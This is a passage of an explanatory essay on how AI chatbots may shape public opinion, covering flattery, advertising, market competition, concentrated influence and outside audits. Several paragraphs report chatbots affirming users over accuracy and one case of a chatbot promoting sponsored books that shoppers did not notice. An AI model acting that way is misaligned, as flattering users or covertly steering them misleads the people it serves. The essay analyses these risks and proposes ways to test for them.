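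Brady and Finkel argue that likes and shares on social media taught people to post more outrage, but a private conversation with a chatbot has no audience to reward them. Flattery might make users more scornful of opponents, as Brady and Finkel fear, or it might just leave them satisfied. There is also no direct evidence yet that advertising has changed ChatGPT's answers. Researchers could test for this by giving the free and paid versions the same conversations every month. If the free version became more flattering while the paid one didn't, that would support Brady and Finkel's prediction.

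### How far competition protects users

Users who dislike how an assistant treats them can try another. Unlike people who leave Facebook, they don't risk losing touch with friends, and they can sometimes bring a summary of their preferences with them. This makes it riskier for a company to let its assistant become inaccurate or full of advertising.

But people can't leave because of a problem they haven't noticed. When a chatbot promoted sponsored books, most shoppers noticed no bias. People attached to a companion chatbot may also be unwilling to replace it.

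Competition could even make flattery worse, because it encourages companies to provide what users like, which isn't always accuracy. People are more willing to return to an AI that affirms them, so a company that made its assistant more candid might lose customers to one that didn't.

### Concentrated influence

If assistants give most people similar answers, the companies that build them could influence public opinion in ways that no single newspaper can. The Argument calls AI a centralising technology. Only the largest companies and states can afford to train the most advanced models, and the leading developers use overlapping data and hire from the same few thousand researchers. People are also visiting fewer other sources. In one study of Google searches in early 2026, the share that ended without a click rose from 54% to 72% when an AI summary appeared.

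A small nudge that pushes everyone in the same direction can matter more than larger nudges in different directions. Suppose feeds convert 3% of voters from the left to the right and another 3% from the right to the left. Opinions have changed, but the election result is the same. If an assistant converts only 1% of voters, all in the same direction, the winning margin changes by 2 percentage points. Experiments that look for polarisation could miss this, because the two sides need not move further apart.

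Convergence can also spread the same mistake to everyone. The network newscasts that Matthews gives as an example of a shared account allowed only a narrow range of opinion. In 1961, the head of CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for speaking in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses in the South. From Arse to Elbow argues that chatbots repeat conventional wisdom, so they will be wrong wherever experts are wrong. According to Hvylya, Williams accepts that experts make mistakes and that a wider range of opinion might be lost.

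Models can also influence people who never use them. The Oxford Internet Institute describes a study by Stratis Tsirtsis and others which found that AI writing tools systematically changed the direction of people's social media posts on contested topics. If many people use the same tool, its bias can appear in thousands of people's posts, and readers may mistake it for a change in public opinion.

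Outside audits of an assistant work best when it gives everyone much the same answers. They reveal less the more it adapts to each user's politics and stored conversations.
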